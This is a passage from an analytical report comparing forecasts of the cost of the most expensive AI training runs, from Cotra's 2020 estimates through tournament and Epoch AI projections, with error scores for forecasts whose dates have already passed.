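All three growth rates are far below the historical trend, and even below the 1.6 times a year that Epoch AI found for large systems in 2023. Cotra expected spending to rise rapidly until 2025, while budgets were still small, and much more slowly afterwards.

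### The 2022 revision

In August 2022 Cotra wrote that a market downturn had hit technology companies especially hard, and that a billion-dollar run by 2025 now seemed "a little less likely", but she gave no new number. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, the largest known run of 2025, cost about half a billion dollars.

In this method, a lower starting cost implies faster growth, whereas in trend extrapolation it lowers every later forecast by the same factor. Cotra's $100 billion for 2040 comes from company finances, so it doesn't change with the starting cost. If the largest run of 2025 cost $300 million, her conservative figure, spending would have to double every 1.8 years to reach $100 billion. A forecaster who considers that growth implausible has to lower the 2040 figure too, and the method doesn't determine by how much.

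In the same update, Cotra greatly raised her estimate of how much compute a dollar would buy. Hadshar quotes three corrections: newer chips did 2 to 3 times as much work per dollar, large companies paid 2 to 3 times less than the rental price Cotra had used, and utilisation had risen from about a third to about a half. Using the midpoint of each range, these corrections together raise compute per dollar about 9.4 times (2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5). Although Cotra also became slightly more cautious about spending, her median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to 2040.

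### Upper bounds and medians

In a separate personal assessment, Hadshar objected that Cotra had used upper bounds where a forecast needs medians. Cotra's figure for 2040 assumes that a company can clearly see the payoff from a transformative model, and her ceiling assumes an effort as large as a national megaproject. Hadshar argued that governments might never get involved on that scale, and that a company could spend 1 percent of GDP only if wealth became very concentrated. Hadshar preferred $650 million for 2025 and a doubling time of three years, which gives about $21 billion for 2040, a fifth of Cotra's figure. Hadshar called these numbers subjective and disclosed a possible bias from having worked for the institute that ran the tournament.

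The $1 billion figure for 2025 also looked high by the standards of 2020. If a project costs ten times as much as its final training run, a $1 billion run implies a project budget of $10 billion, nearly 40 percent of the roughly $26 billion that Google then spent on research and development each year.

Hadshar's objection is right for forecasts of the most expensive run in a given year. Cotra asked what a company would be willing and able to pay if a transformative model seemed within reach, which is a sensible question when the goal is to predict when transformative AI will arrive. An unconditional forecast of spending also has to cover futures in which no such model seems within reach. Someone who sees a 40 percent chance that one will seem within reach by 2040, and expects much cheaper runs otherwise, should have a median forecast well below $100 billion.

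The objection is now somewhat weaker, because developers have not waited for proof. A $10 billion project is no longer extravagant for a company like Anthropic, which spent almost that much on compute in the third quarter of 2026.

### Whether one company could spend a nation's share

The precedents for the 1 percent ceiling are government projects, which can be funded through taxes, unlike a company's. On Cotra's assumptions, a training run costing 1 percent of GDP would be part of a project costing 5 percent, or about $1.2 trillion for the US in 2021. A company that holds cash equal to 10 percent of its market value and can borrow another 10 to 50 percent can raise 20 to 60 percent of that value. It would need a market value of roughly $2 trillion to $6 trillion to pay for the project.

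The companies Cotra had in mind were worth about $1 trillion each, so none of them could have funded such a project alone. Several technology companies had passed $2 trillion by the end of 2025, so the low end of the range is possible if lenders would lend half of a company's value for one project. A company can put a larger share of its money into one project than a government can, because it has no armies or pensions to pay for, but it has far less money overall.

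A multinational company also depends on more than one country's economy, which is an argument for tying the ceiling to world output. Cotra considered this, but she thought people coordinate less well globally than within a nation, so she would have wanted a smaller percentage of world output. She kept national GDP because it offered more points of comparison. If spending doubles every two years, even a ceiling four times higher would be reached only a little over four years later.

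A more serious difficulty is that somebody has to build the cluster before anyone can rent it. Cotra priced compute at the hourly rate for renting a V100 chip, about $1, so her figures are cloud-price costs. At late-2026 prices, a cluster of 280,000 H100-equivalents costs about $14 billion, almost 12 times the $1.2 billion cost of a 90-day run on it. At that ratio, a 90-day run costing 1 percent of GDP needs a cluster costing about 12 percent of GDP, more than three times the Apollo total. A year-long run with the same budget needs a cluster costing about 3 percent of GDP, which is close to the Apollo total.

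The owner could recover much of this cost by reusing the cluster, but lenders have to believe that it will have other paying work. Cotra's ratio of 2 to 10 covers salaries, data and experiments, but not the machines' remaining useful life after the run. Her $100 billion run in 2040 would need more than $1 trillion of hardware and buildings if it lasted 90 days. That is feasible only if the same machines can also earn enormous revenue from customers.

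### Starting from expected profit

Cotra saw room for a more detailed method, which would start from what a company could expect to earn. The forecaster estimates how much value a transformative model would add to the world economy, what share of it the developer would keep, and how large the company would be by then. The most that a rational company would spend on the project is then roughly

probability of success × value created per year × share kept × discounted years of profit

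and dividing by the ratio of project cost to final-run cost gives the spending on the run.

Suppose a model adds $1 trillion a year to the world economy, its developer keeps 10 percent, and the profits last ten years. With a discount rate of 10 percent, a dollar a year for ten years is worth $6.14 today. If the project has a 30 percent chance of success, the company should be willing to spend up to $184 billion on it, which leaves $37 billion for the final run if the whole project costs five times as much as that run. If the developer keeps only 2 percent and has a 10 percent chance of success, the amount left for the final run falls to $2.5 billion.

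The answer changes fifteenfold between the two cases, though the company's ability to borrow stays the same. Unlike the budget method, the profit method shows why a company might decline to spend money it could easily raise. But nobody has good evidence on what share of the value a developer would keep. Competition adds to the difficulty, because rivals drive down prices, yet each may spend heavily in the hope of being first.

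Actual spending could also differ from the rational amount. An owner with philanthropic or exploratory motives might pay for a run that would never earn back its cost. Cotra thought companies were more likely to spend too little, because profits from transformative AI could be unprecedented while capital would remain limited. The two methods therefore work best together, with expected profit used to estimate how much a company would want to spend and its finances used to estimate how much it could.

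### Company budgets in 2026

Cotra's estimate of what a company could raise has held up well, and if anything it was too low. She expected an AI project to reach hundreds of billions of dollars only by about 2040. In November 2026 Anthropic, which did not exist when she wrote, disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*

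However, the commitments cover several years and every use of compute, including serving customers, so they are not the budget of one project, let alone the cost of one run. They also differ from the cash in Cotra's calculation, which a few executives could redirect to a single venture. The commitments fall due later, and Anthropic will need future revenue or new investment to pay them.

By a rough calculation, the largest run would cost less than 1 percent of the $895 billion, whether Anthropic spent the money over ten years or five. If all of it were for compute and Anthropic spent it evenly over ten years, it would come to about $90 billion a year. On the shares assumed earlier for Anthropic (half for research and development, and a tenth of that half for final runs), a year's final runs would cost about $4.5 billion in total, and the largest $2.2 billion to $3.6 billion. Spending the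 money in five years would double these figures.

Astral Codex Ten says Cotra was "pretty close on willingness to spend" and more or less predicted the boom in data-centre construction. That judgment is fair for total investment, but total investment is only indirect evidence about the cost of the largest run.

The weakest step in Cotra's derivation now appears to be dividing a project's total cost by 2 to 10 to get the cost of its final run. GPT-4's full development cost about 3.5 to 5 times as much as its final run, which is within that range. But OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 cost ten times as much as its final runs, excluding salaries. The two ratios are not strictly comparable, but there is no sign yet that the ratio is falling as Cotra expected. If it stays at 10, the final run of a $450 billion project would cost $45 billion, less than half of her figure for 2040.

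The ceiling of 1 percent of US GDP is still far above the cost of any actual run. Assuming 3 percent annual growth since 2021, it would be about $270 billion in 2026, while the largest run completed by late that year cost about $1 billion.

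## How the choice of anchor spreads the forecasts

Between 2020 and early 2023, forecasters using these methods arrived at very different costs for the largest run of 2030. Only the tournament's participants forecast that year directly. The other figures below are calculated from a starting cost and a growth rate.

| Forecast | Starting cost | OOM per year | Cost in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, median (2022) | $35 million at the end of 2024 | 0.08 | $100 million |
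| Minerva, trend for large systems (2023) | $3.27 million in mid-2022 | 0.2 | $100 million |
| Cottier's adjusted view (2023) | $380 million in 2025 | 0.2 | $3.8 billion |
| Cotra (2020) | $1 billion in 2025 | 0.12–0.15 | $4 billion to $6 billion |
| Minerva, trend for all systems (2023) | $3.27 million in mid-2022 | 0.49 | $15 billion |

The tournament's figure is for the end of 2030 and the others are for the start, but this makes little difference. The table omits Lohn and Musser's tenfold annual growth because they projected it only to show that it could not last.

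The highest figure is about 150 times the lowest. Both are among the projections from Minerva, which all use the same starting cost and date and come from Epoch AI's 2023 study. Cottier's adjusted view, in the same study, falls between the two extremes.

### Separating starting cost from growth

If two forecasts start from the same date, the gap between them has two parts:

log10(cost A / cost B) = log10(start A / start B) + (growth A − growth B) × years

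The first part is the same in every future year, while the second increases with time.

In two of the comparisons, the gap comes entirely from one source. The Minerva projections have the same starting cost and differ only in growth, by 0.29 OOM a year, which over 7.5 years adds up to 2.2 OOM, or a factor of 150. Cottier's adjusted view and the trend for large systems both use a growth rate of 0.2 OOM a year and differ only in starting cost, so the gap between them would still be 37-fold in 2040.

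Forecasts can have different starting costs partly because they assume different growth before the starting date. At 0.2 OOM a year, Minerva's $3.27 million becomes about $10 million by the start of 2025. Cottier instead extended it at about 0.5 OOM a year, which gave $60 million, then raised that to $200 million to correct for bias in the cost estimates, and to $380 million because other people's estimates were higher. The faster growth raised the starting cost about sixfold, and the two adjustments together raised it about sixfold again, so on a logarithmic scale about half of the gap comes from disagreement about growth between mid-2022 and 2025.

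Cotra and the tournament are easier to compare because both forecasts begin around the start of 2025. Cotra's $1 billion is 29 times the superforecasters' $35 million, a gap of 1.46 OOM. If spending doubles every 2.5 years, as in Hadshar's version of Cotra's forecast, it grows by 0.120 OOM a year. The superforecasters' average doubling time of 8.4 years is equivalent to 0.036. The effect of growth matches that of the starting cost after

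years = 1.46 / (0.120 − 0.036) = about 17

or around 2042. With Cotra's two-year doubling time, it takes only 13 years. The superforecasters actually expected faster growth before 2030 than after it, and using their separate medians moves the date back by about a year:

| End of year | Cotra | Tournament | Gap | Factor from starting cost | Factor from growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $1 billion | $35 million | 29 times | 29 | 1 |
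| 2030 | $5.3 billion | $100 million | 53 times | 29 | 1.8 |
| 2040 | $84 billion | $173 million | 490 times | 29 | 17 |
| 2050 | $550 billion | $300 million | 1,800 times | 29 | 64 |

The tournament's figure for 2040 is an interpolation, and Cotra's for 2050 is her ceiling of 1 percent of GDP. On a logarithmic scale, the difference in starting cost accounts for 85 percent of the gap between the two forecasts in 2030 but only 45 percent in 2050, so better information about current costs would have removed a much smaller share of the later gap.

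For other pairs, growth outweighs the starting point much sooner. Minerva's cost, extended at 0.49 OOM a year, reaches about $55 million at the start of 2025, one-eighteenth of Cotra's figure. But this projection grows so much faster than hers that it overtakes it in 2028 and is about three or four times higher by 2030.

Two forecasts can also agree in one year by accident. For 2030, Cottier's adjusted view gives $3.8 billion and Cotra's forecast with a 2.5-year doubling time gives $4 billion. Cottier started from a lower cost but assumed faster growth, and these differences nearly cancel by 2030. For 2035, the forecasts are $38 billion and $16 billion. The agreement in 2030 would be weak confirmation in any case, because Cottier had cut the growth rate partly out of deference to Cotra.

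### Where the 29-fold gap came from

Cotra and the tournament's participants disagreed about the present as well as the future. Cotra had thought it quite likely that someone would complete a run costing at least $20 million by the end of 2020 and one costing at least $80 million by the end of 2021. In October 2022, one tournament team still put the going rate at about $10 million. These starting points differ by a factor of eight, so disagreement about what would happen before 2025 accounts for a factor of less than four in the gap between the forecasts.

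Unreleased models may explain part of the gap between Cotra's forecast and the tournament's. Cotra guessed that the largest private run cost 2 to 8 times as much as AlphaStar, which was published, but the tournament's participants did not highlight this possibility in their forecasts. Multiplying their $35 million forecast by 2 to 8 gives $70 million to $280 million, which reduces the gap to a factor of 4 to 14. Hadshar notes that the tournament's forecast would then be more comparable with Cotra's conservative figure of $300 million.

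Cottier also tried to reconcile Cotra's figure with the historical data. Minerva's estimated cost was probably too low, so Cottier assumed that the true record cost was ten times higher and projected it forward at the slower growth rate for large systems. This gave about $130 million for 2025, still an eighth of Cotra's $1 billion.

### Differences in definition

Changing the definition of cost can move a forecast almost as much as switching from the tournament's starting cost to Cotra's. GPT-4's acquisition cost was 20 times its amortised cost. If that ratio held in 2030, a forecast of $100 million in amortised cost would be equivalent to a forecast of $2 billion in acquisition cost for the same run.

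However, differing definitions do not explain much of the gap between Cotra's forecasts and the tournament's. Cotra's figures and the $4.6 million estimate for GPT-3 that one tournament team quoted both came from rental prices.

The Minerva projections are less comparable with the other forecasts because they include only the cost of the chips. For GPT-3, Epoch AI calculated $1.1 million with this kind of method, about a quarter of the rental-based estimate. Nearly all of the difference arises because Epoch AI charged $0.52 per chip-hour instead of $1.50 and assumed that the chips ran at 35 percent of their peak speed instead of 25 percent.

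If the same factor of four applied to Minerva, its faster projection for 2030 would rise from $15 billion to about $60 billion. The tournament's forecast would stay near $100 million, so using one definition throughout would widen the largest gap from 150-fold to about 600-fold. Forecasters should still use one definition, but doing so may not bring their forecasts closer together.

It is not always clear which definition applies to a published number. The rental-based estimate for AlphaGo Zero, $35 million, was about 23 times Epoch AI's. Chip prices account for a large part of the difference. DeepMind generated the practice games on Google's first TPUs, which the rental-based estimate priced at $6.50 an hour each, compared with $0.31 for a graphics chip.

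In 2017, *Wired* also reported $35 million, a figure it attributed to DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Cottier took this to be the purchase price of the hardware, which DeepMind had probably used for other projects as well. The same number could therefore be the cost of the computing at cloud prices or the cost of buying the hardware, and someone who copies it without its definition may start a forecast from the wrong type of cost.

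### Uncertainty within and between methods

Most of these forecasts came with a range, but the ranges do not account for the choice of method. Carrying the published ranges for starting costs and growth rates forward to 2030 gives:

| Forecast | Central figure for 2030 | 90% range for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Minerva, trend for all systems | $15 billion | $2 billion to $52 billion |
| Minerva, trend for large systems | $100 million | $18 million to $3.3 billion |
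| Cottier's adjusted view | $3.8 billion | $400 million to $23 billion |

The Minerva ranges include only uncertainty about growth. The range for Cottier's adjusted view also includes uncertainty about the starting cost, and assumes the two errors are independent.

The superforecasters' median 95th percentile for 2030 was $250 million. This is below the low end of the range for Cottier's adjusted view and one-eighth of the low end for the all-systems trend. A $400 million run in 2030 would have been surprisingly expensive according to the tournament's forecasts but surprisingly cheap according to Cottier's adjusted view.

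Cottier treated the interval from the regression as only part of the uncertainty. The all-systems trend gave a 90 percent interval of 2031 to 2036 for a $233 billion run, but Cottier's adjusted best guess was 2040, because Cottier doubted that the trend would continue.

The tournament's range, which runs from the median 5th percentile to the median 95th, also leaves out disagreement, but for a different reason. It describes how uncertain a typical participant was. Some participants had followed Cotra and expected rapid growth, but a minority with very high forecasts has little effect on a median. Hadshar warns that the range is not directly comparable with Epoch AI's intervals.

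To include both kinds of uncertainty, a forecaster can work with the logarithms of the costs and add their variances:

total variance = average variance within methods + variance between their central forecasts

The typical standard deviation within a method is about 0.5 OOM, based on the three ranges above and the tournament's. The central forecasts in the first table have a standard deviation of about 1 OOM. Because variance is the square of the standard deviation, disagreement between methods makes up about four-fifths of the total variance. These figures are rough because three of the five forecasts come from one study and the five are not a random sample.

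The combined 90 percent range for 2030 runs from about $17 million to $90 billion, which is far too wide to be useful. Its lower end is less than half of GPT-4's amortised cost. Averaging the methods keeps outdated anchors in the forecast, so a forecaster would do better to first discard any starting cost that recent runs have already exceeded.

### The effect on Cotra's model

Cotra's model multiplies spending on the largest run by the compute a dollar buys, and compares the product with the compute that transformative AI might require. Better algorithms gradually reduce that requirement.

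Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute kept Cotra's estimate of the initial requirement but replaced her inputs for spending, hardware and algorithms with the superforecasters' medians. They also tried the ends of the superforecasters' ranges. The probabilities that the necessary compute would be affordable changed as follows:

| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
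| Cotra, 2020 | 8% | 46% | 78% | 2050 |
| Superforecasters, most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
| Superforecasters, most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

Hadshar found that, of the inputs the superforecasters replaced, growth in spending made the most difference, and the other main factor was the rate at which computing gets cheaper. The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, with compute requirements halving every 1.6 years rather than every 2 to 3.5. But this did not offset the slower growth in spending and slower fall in hardware prices that they also expected.

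Cotra's ceiling on spending helps explain why growth matters more than the starting cost in her model. With a doubling time of 2.5 years, spending that starts at $1 billion reaches the ceiling of 1 percent of US GDP in about 2047. If it starts at $35 million instead, it reaches the ceiling in about 2061, and from then on the two paths are identical.

Slower growth has a more lasting effect. If spending starts at $1 billion but doubles only every 8.4 years, it reaches about $490 billion in 2100, a fifth of the ceiling for that year. If it also starts at the superforecasters' cost, it reaches only $17 billion.

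The median date of 2090 comes from running Cotra's model with the superforecasters' inputs, and is not their own prediction. With those inputs, the model gives a 35 percent chance that the compute will be affordable by 2070. When the organisers asked the superforecasters directly for the probability of transformative AI by that year, their median answer was 3.75 percent. They probably rejected other parts of the model too, so the exercise shows how much their inputs change the model's forecast, not what they believed about transformative AI.

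### A second model

Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute repeated the test with Epoch AI's Direct Approach, a similar model from May 2023. The model estimates the compute requirement from the measured relationship between compute and language model performance. The median date for transformative AI was 2036 with Epoch AI's default inputs, 2052 with the experts' inputs, and 2065 with the superforecasters' inputs.

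The experts' starting cost was $60 million, about the same as Epoch AI's, so it cannot explain the 16-year delay. Hadshar found that growth in spending had the largest effect, closely followed by progress in algorithms, and that current spending had very little effect. The model's output varies slightly each time it runs, so the dates are averages of five runs.

Hadshar describes Epoch AI's default inputs as extrapolations of historical trends, but the default range for spending growth was 34 to 91 percent a year, well below Cottier's trend of about 210 percent a year for all systems. The range is much closer to Cottier's adjusted rate of 0.2 OOM (58 percent) a year, which includes a large cut for an expected slowdown. Entering the unadjusted trend would have increased the disagreement with the tournament over growth rates.

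### Kokotajlo's reply

Kokotajlo thought this comparison left out the most important disagreement, over how much compute transformative AI would require. He replied that changing only Cotra's requirement to one he considered reasonable would put the median date around 2030. A requirement higher than hers could make the date as late as anyone liked. Because the tournament had not asked about this input, he regarded the exercise as practice for the real question.

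Hadshar agreed that the requirement was more subjective than the other inputs and affected the result more, but replied that those inputs still mattered to anyone who accepted Cotra's requirement. For them, switching to the tournament's inputs would delay the median date by about 40 years.

How much the requirement matters also depends on how fast spending grows. At Cotra's rates, spending and cheaper hardware together increase affordable compute by about 0.24 OOM a year until spending reaches its ceiling. Ignoring algorithmic progress, a tenfold higher requirement therefore takes about four more years to reach. At the superforecasters' rates, affordable compute grows by only 0.11 OOM a year, so the same increase takes about nine years. If two people disagree about the requirement by a factor of a million, their dates differ by about 25 years at Cotra's rates and 55 at the superforecasters'.

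Kokotajlo's lower requirement would also make the starting cost matter more. If the required compute is only slightly more than the largest current run used, growth has little time to accumulate, and a 29-fold error in the starting cost can change the date by more than a decade (about 13 years at the superforecasters' rates).

Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective seems to contradict Kokotajlo. Cotra had combined several guesses about the requirement, based on quantities such as the computing power of a human brain and the total computation performed during evolution. These guesses, the "biological anchors" of her title, are estimates of compute, not cost. According to the retrospective, the highest and lowest guesses roughly cancel out, and keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the model's estimates.

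This test differs from Kokotajlo's because it removes the extremes of Cotra's distribution but leaves the middle where it was, whereas Kokotajlo wanted to move the middle. The retrospective therefore gives some reason to worry less about Cotra's more exotic guesses, but it does not refute the claim that a much lower requirement would bring the date forward by decades. According to the retrospective, most of the model's error came from her assumption that algorithms would improve by 30 percent a year, when they improved by about 200 percent.

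## How past forecasts have fared

Several of these forecasts were for dates that have now passed. Their errors are easiest to compare in orders of magnitude:

error in OOM = log10(forecast cost / actual cost)

A forecast of twice the actual cost scores +0.3, and one of half the actual cost scores −0.3. Percentage errors would treat overestimates and underestimates unequally, because a forecast can be 900 percent too high but never more than 100 percent too low.

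| Forecast | Date it was for | Forecast cost | Best estimate of actual cost | Error (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra (2020) | End of 2020 | at least $20 million | $4.6 million | +0.6 |
| Cotra (2020) | End of 2021 | at least $80 million | about $10 million | +0.9 |
| Lohn and Musser (2022) | 2021 | $450 million | about $10 million | +1.7 |
| Tournament superforecasters (2022) | End of 2024 | $35 million | $390 million | −1.0 |
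| Amodei (April 2024) | 2024 | about $1 billion | $390 million | +0.4 |
| Cottier's trend (2023) | Start of 2025 | $60 million | $260 million (chips only) | −0.6 |
| Cottier's adjusted view (2023) | Start of 2025 | $380 million | $390 million | 0.0 |
| Cotra (2020) | 2025 | $1 billion | $490 million | +0.3 |
| Cottier and colleagues (2024) | Start of 2027 | $1 billion | $400 million so far | +0.4 (provisional) |

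The costs that forecasts are compared with are also estimates. For 2021, Epoch AI estimated the hardware cost of Megatron-Turing NLG at $2.1 million using the general trend in chip prices, and at $3.0 million using the price of the chips that trained it. For GPT-3, the same kind of calculation gave about a quarter of the estimate based on rental prices, so the most expensive run of 2021 probably cost around $10 million at rental prices.

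The 2024 figure is for GPT-4.5. OpenAI released it in February 2025, but Epoch AI thinks its training probably ended in September 2024. Cottier's trend projection included only the cost of chips, written off over two years. By that definition, GPT-4.5 cost about $260 million at $25,000 a chip.

### The early forecasts were too high

Lohn and Musser published their $450 million figure for 2021 after that year had ended, so it was a claim about the recent past. The error is smaller when the figure is compared with estimates based on rental prices. Compared with Epoch AI's hardware estimates, it is off by more than two orders of magnitude. They were trying to show that the old trend could not last, and an error this large suggests that it had already ended.

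The accuracy of Cotra's two early milestones also depends on how one prices the compute. She valued AlphaStar's 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP at about $1 million. At that rate, GPT-3 would have cost $2.5 million, and her error for 2020 would rise to +0.9. But if AlphaGo Zero cost $35 million at rental prices, it passed her first milestone in 2017.

She was also forecasting the largest run anyone had completed, whether publicly or in secret. If private runs cost 2 to 8 times as much as public ones, as she guessed, the largest run of 2020 cost $9 million to $37 million, which would make her forecast of $20 million reasonable. Under the same assumption, the largest run of 2021 cost $20 million to $80 million, so her second milestone would be right only at the very top of that range. No evidence of such a run has emerged since.

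Her forecast for 2025 was much closer, partly because two errors cancelled. She had started too high and then expected too little growth. From the end of 2021 to 2025, her figures rose 12.5-fold, while the estimated record rose about 49-fold. Her forecast was in 2020 dollars, and US prices rose by about a quarter over the next five years, so adjusting for inflation raises the error from +0.3 to +0.4. Her conservative figure of $300 million was too low by about as much.

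### The tournament's forecast for 2024

The superforecasters' median was about eleven times too low, and GPT-4's training cost had probably passed it before the tournament closed. At rental prices, GPT-4 cost $78 million, which already exceeded the superforecasters' 95th percentile of $70 million for the end of 2024.

The experts' forecast of $60 million was slightly better, with an error of −0.8. They had started well above the superforecasters but lowered their forecast during the discussion, which took it further from the eventual cost.

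In an early comparison in 2023, Hadshar found it striking that the tournament's forecast was already wrong, although participants had made it after Cotra made hers and for an earlier date. Nobody could tell then which forecast would end up closer, because Cotra's $1 billion was still far above any known run. It is now fairly clear that Cotra was closer, as her forecast was too high by a factor of about two and the superforecasters' was too low by a factor of eleven.

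A different definition of cost could change this verdict, but −1.0 is the fairer score. Cottier and colleagues put the amortised cost of the most expensive model released by the end of 2023 at $40 million, and against that figure the superforecasters' error almost disappears. However, the question also covered unreleased models and ran for another year, and the current costs the teams quoted came from rental prices.

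### The official scoring

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. The institute's published summary gives no outcome for the spending question. Under the tournament's rules, a panel of experts would decide the answer if no authoritative source existed, and OpenAI has not published the cost of GPT-4.5.

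The AI results that the summary does give show the same pattern as the spending forecast. For four AI outcomes (three scores on standard tests and a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad), the superforecasters had given what actually happened an average probability of 9.7 percent, and AI specialists had given it 24.6 percent. For the Olympiad result, which AI systems achieved in July 2025, the superforecasters' figure was 2.3 percent and the specialists' was 8.6 percent.

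The superforecasters overestimated progress in removing carbon dioxide from the air. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that their median forecast for the amount machines would capture in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes, while the actual amount was 0.01 million. The forecast was 1.5 orders of magnitude too high, a larger error than their underestimate of AI spending. A general tendency to expect slow technological change therefore doesn't explain their $35 million forecast for AI.

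The institute's two simple rules, no change and trend extrapolation, can also be applied to the spending question. Starting from the $10 million that one team had in mind, the no-change rule gives an error of −1.6. Trend extrapolation, with spending tripling each year (roughly the historical rate), gives $108 million and an error of −0.6. The superforecasters did better than the no-change rule but worse than trend extrapolation.

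### Amodei's billion-dollar run

Amodei, who said in April 2024 that someone would spend close to a billion dollars on a single run that year, had far better information than anyone in the tournament. Even so, the score depends almost entirely on what he meant:

| What the billion dollars covers | Estimate for GPT-4.5 | Error (OOM) |
|---|---|---|
| Final run at rental prices | $390 million | +0.4 |
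| Development compute, at 2.2 times the final run | $860 million | +0.1 |
| Purchase of the cluster, at $40,000 per chip | $2.5 billion | −0.4 |
| Development compute, at 10 times the final run | $3.9 billion | −0.6 |

The ratio of 2.2 is based on models from 2020 to 2023. The ratio of 10 is based on OpenAI's total research and development compute in 2024, which included work on other models. The ratio for GPT-4.5 is presumably between the two. Amodei's forecast can be judged right, too high or too low, depending on the definition used.

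Cottier and colleagues also report that he expected runs of up to ten billion dollars within the following two years. That was much too high for the cost of one final run, since it is more than the $6.8 billion that Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025. The figure looks modest as the price of a cluster, because the site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana is a $35 billion one.

### Two forecasts from the same study

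Cottier's 2023 study contains the best forecast for 2025 and also one of the worst. Its trend forecast of $60 million was too low by 0.6 orders of magnitude under the study's own definition of cost, and by 0.8 at rental prices. Its adjusted forecast of $380 million almost exactly matches the estimate for GPT-4.5.

Cottier's two upward corrections, both based largely on judgment, were in the right direction. But the 90 percent interval ran from $55 million to $1.5 billion, a factor of 27, so it was partly luck that the outcome fell so close to the middle. Before deferring to others, Cottier had estimated $200 million, which was too low by a factor of about 2.

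The slow growth rate in the adjusted forecast has also been accurate so far. At 0.2 OOM a year, $380 million at the start of 2025 becomes about $910 million by late 2026, close to the central estimate of $1 billion for the most expensive run completed by then. Cottier meant the rate as a long-run average, so two years of agreement are only weak evidence that it will hold in later years.

### A billion dollars by the start of 2027

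The period covered by Cottier and colleagues' 2024 projection ends in a few weeks. They forecast the amortised cost, in 2023 dollars, of the most expensive publicly announced model. Poleg's chart of Epoch AI's database uses the same measure, and its highest figure as of July 2026 was about $400 million. Unless a new estimate raises that figure, the projection will be 0.4 orders of magnitude too high.

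In July 2025 the projection looked slightly too low. Growth of 2.4 times a year from GPT-4's cost of $40 million gives about $305 million for that month, when the record was already near $400 million, an error of −0.1. By July 2026 the projected cost had risen to $740 million but the record had not changed, so the error was +0.3. Because records rise in steps and trend lines rise smoothly, a forecast's score depends on whether the deadline falls just after a step or just before the next one.

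The database may also have missed the most expensive run. If that run cost about $1 billion at rental prices, its amortised cost was between $500 million and $1 billion, and the projection's error is between 0 and +0.3.

Epoch AI's other projection from 2024, which Fortune published, has fared worse. In it, costs triple each year to reach $140 billion by 2030, which implies about $5.2 billion at the start of 2027. That is 0.7 OOM above the central estimate for late 2026 and 0.4 OOM above the top of that estimate's range. Fortune warned of "huge uncertainty" because so little was public about what models like GPT-4 cost.

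### Was it the method or the starting cost?

Three forecasts for around the start of 2025 were far too low: the tournament's and the two extensions of Minerva's cost. Each combined an old starting cost with a growth assumption. Replacing the starting cost with GPT-4's, and leaving the growth alone, separates the two:

| Forecast | As made | Error (OOM) | Starting from GPT-4 | Error (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
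| Tournament superforecasters | $35 million | −1.0 | $273 million | −0.2 |
| Minerva, trend for all systems | $60 million | −0.6 | $600 million | +0.4 |
| Minerva, trend for large systems | $10 million | −1.4 | $120 million | −0.3 |

The first row uses GPT-4's rental-price cost of $78 million and the multiplier of 3.5 that raised one team's figure from $10 million to $35 million. The other rows use GPT-4's amortised cost of $40 million and growth from August 2022.

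In all three cases, most of the error came from the starting cost, which accounts for about 85 percent of the tournament's error on a logarithmic scale. The trend for all systems would have been too high with a current starting cost, so its growth rate cannot explain why its forecast was too low.

However, nobody outside OpenAI could have used GPT-4's cost in October 2022. The most expensive model the teams could see was Minerva, a version of PaLM that cost only slightly more than PaLM itself, and the highest estimate of PaLM's cost was $23.1 million. Multiplying that by 3.5 gives $81 million, still 0.7 OOM too low. Careful research would have removed about a third of the error, and the rest arose because the most expensive model was still secret. The Metaculus crowd, forecasting after GPT-4's release, came within about 0.1 OOM of the result for one of the years it forecast.

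The starting cost does little to explain the errors in longer-range forecasts. By late 2024, the cost of GPT-4.5 had passed the tournament's 95th percentile for 2030 and its median for 2050. Because the cost of the largest run to date cannot fall, these forecasts have already proved too low, years before their deadlines.

The forecast for 2030 would have been too low even with a better starting cost. Its median of $100 million was ten times one team's starting cost, and ten times GPT-4's $78 million is only $780 million. The most expensive run had probably passed that by late 2026, with four years to go. The error comes from the small multiplier rather than the method of multiplying, since a forecaster can choose any factor.

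### How much the scores can bear

Four of the nine scores in the first table depend on GPT-4.5 alone, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what it cost. The 80 percent range for its cost is $200 million to $750 million. If the true figure was $750 million, the tournament's error grows to −1.3, Amodei's shrinks to +0.1, and that of Cottier's adjusted view goes from zero to −0.3. Errors of 0.3 or less are therefore too small to rank forecasters by. The tournament's error and Lohn and Musser's are large enough to remain after any plausible revision.

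A single company's decision can also change a forecast's score, regardless of how well reasoned the forecast was. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI had raised training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered GPT model but broke the pattern with GPT-5, which used less than GPT-4.5. If OpenAI had kept to the pattern, GPT-5 would have cost roughly $3 billion in 2025, after allowing for cheaper chips. Cotra's $1 billion forecast would then have been 0.5 OOM too low instead of 0.3 OOM too high.

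The forecasts are not independent tests either. Cotra relied on OpenAI's 2018 study, as did Lohn and Musser, and Cottier lowered the growth rate partly because of Cotra. Epoch AI produced several of the forecasts and also most of the cost estimates used to judge them. If its estimates are consistently too low, its forecasts look more accurate than they are.

None of the scores here tests the method of working back from a spending ceiling. Cotra used that method only for 2040 and later. She judged her $1 billion forecast for 2025 consistent with the recent pace of growth and with the resources of companies such as Google. The longest forecast with a result covers about five years, so nobody has a track record for forecasts of 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to learn from its 2030 questions whether people who forecast well over two or three years also do so over five to eight.

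## Building a forecast to 2030 and testing it against money, chips and power

Over the four years to the end of 2030, the growth rate affects the forecast more than the starting cost does. The forecast below covers the most expensive final training run that any developer completes by then, even if the developer doesn't release the model. It uses what the run's chip-hours would cost to rent, in 2026 dollars, and starts from the late-2026 estimate of $1 billion, with a range of $500 million to $2 billion.

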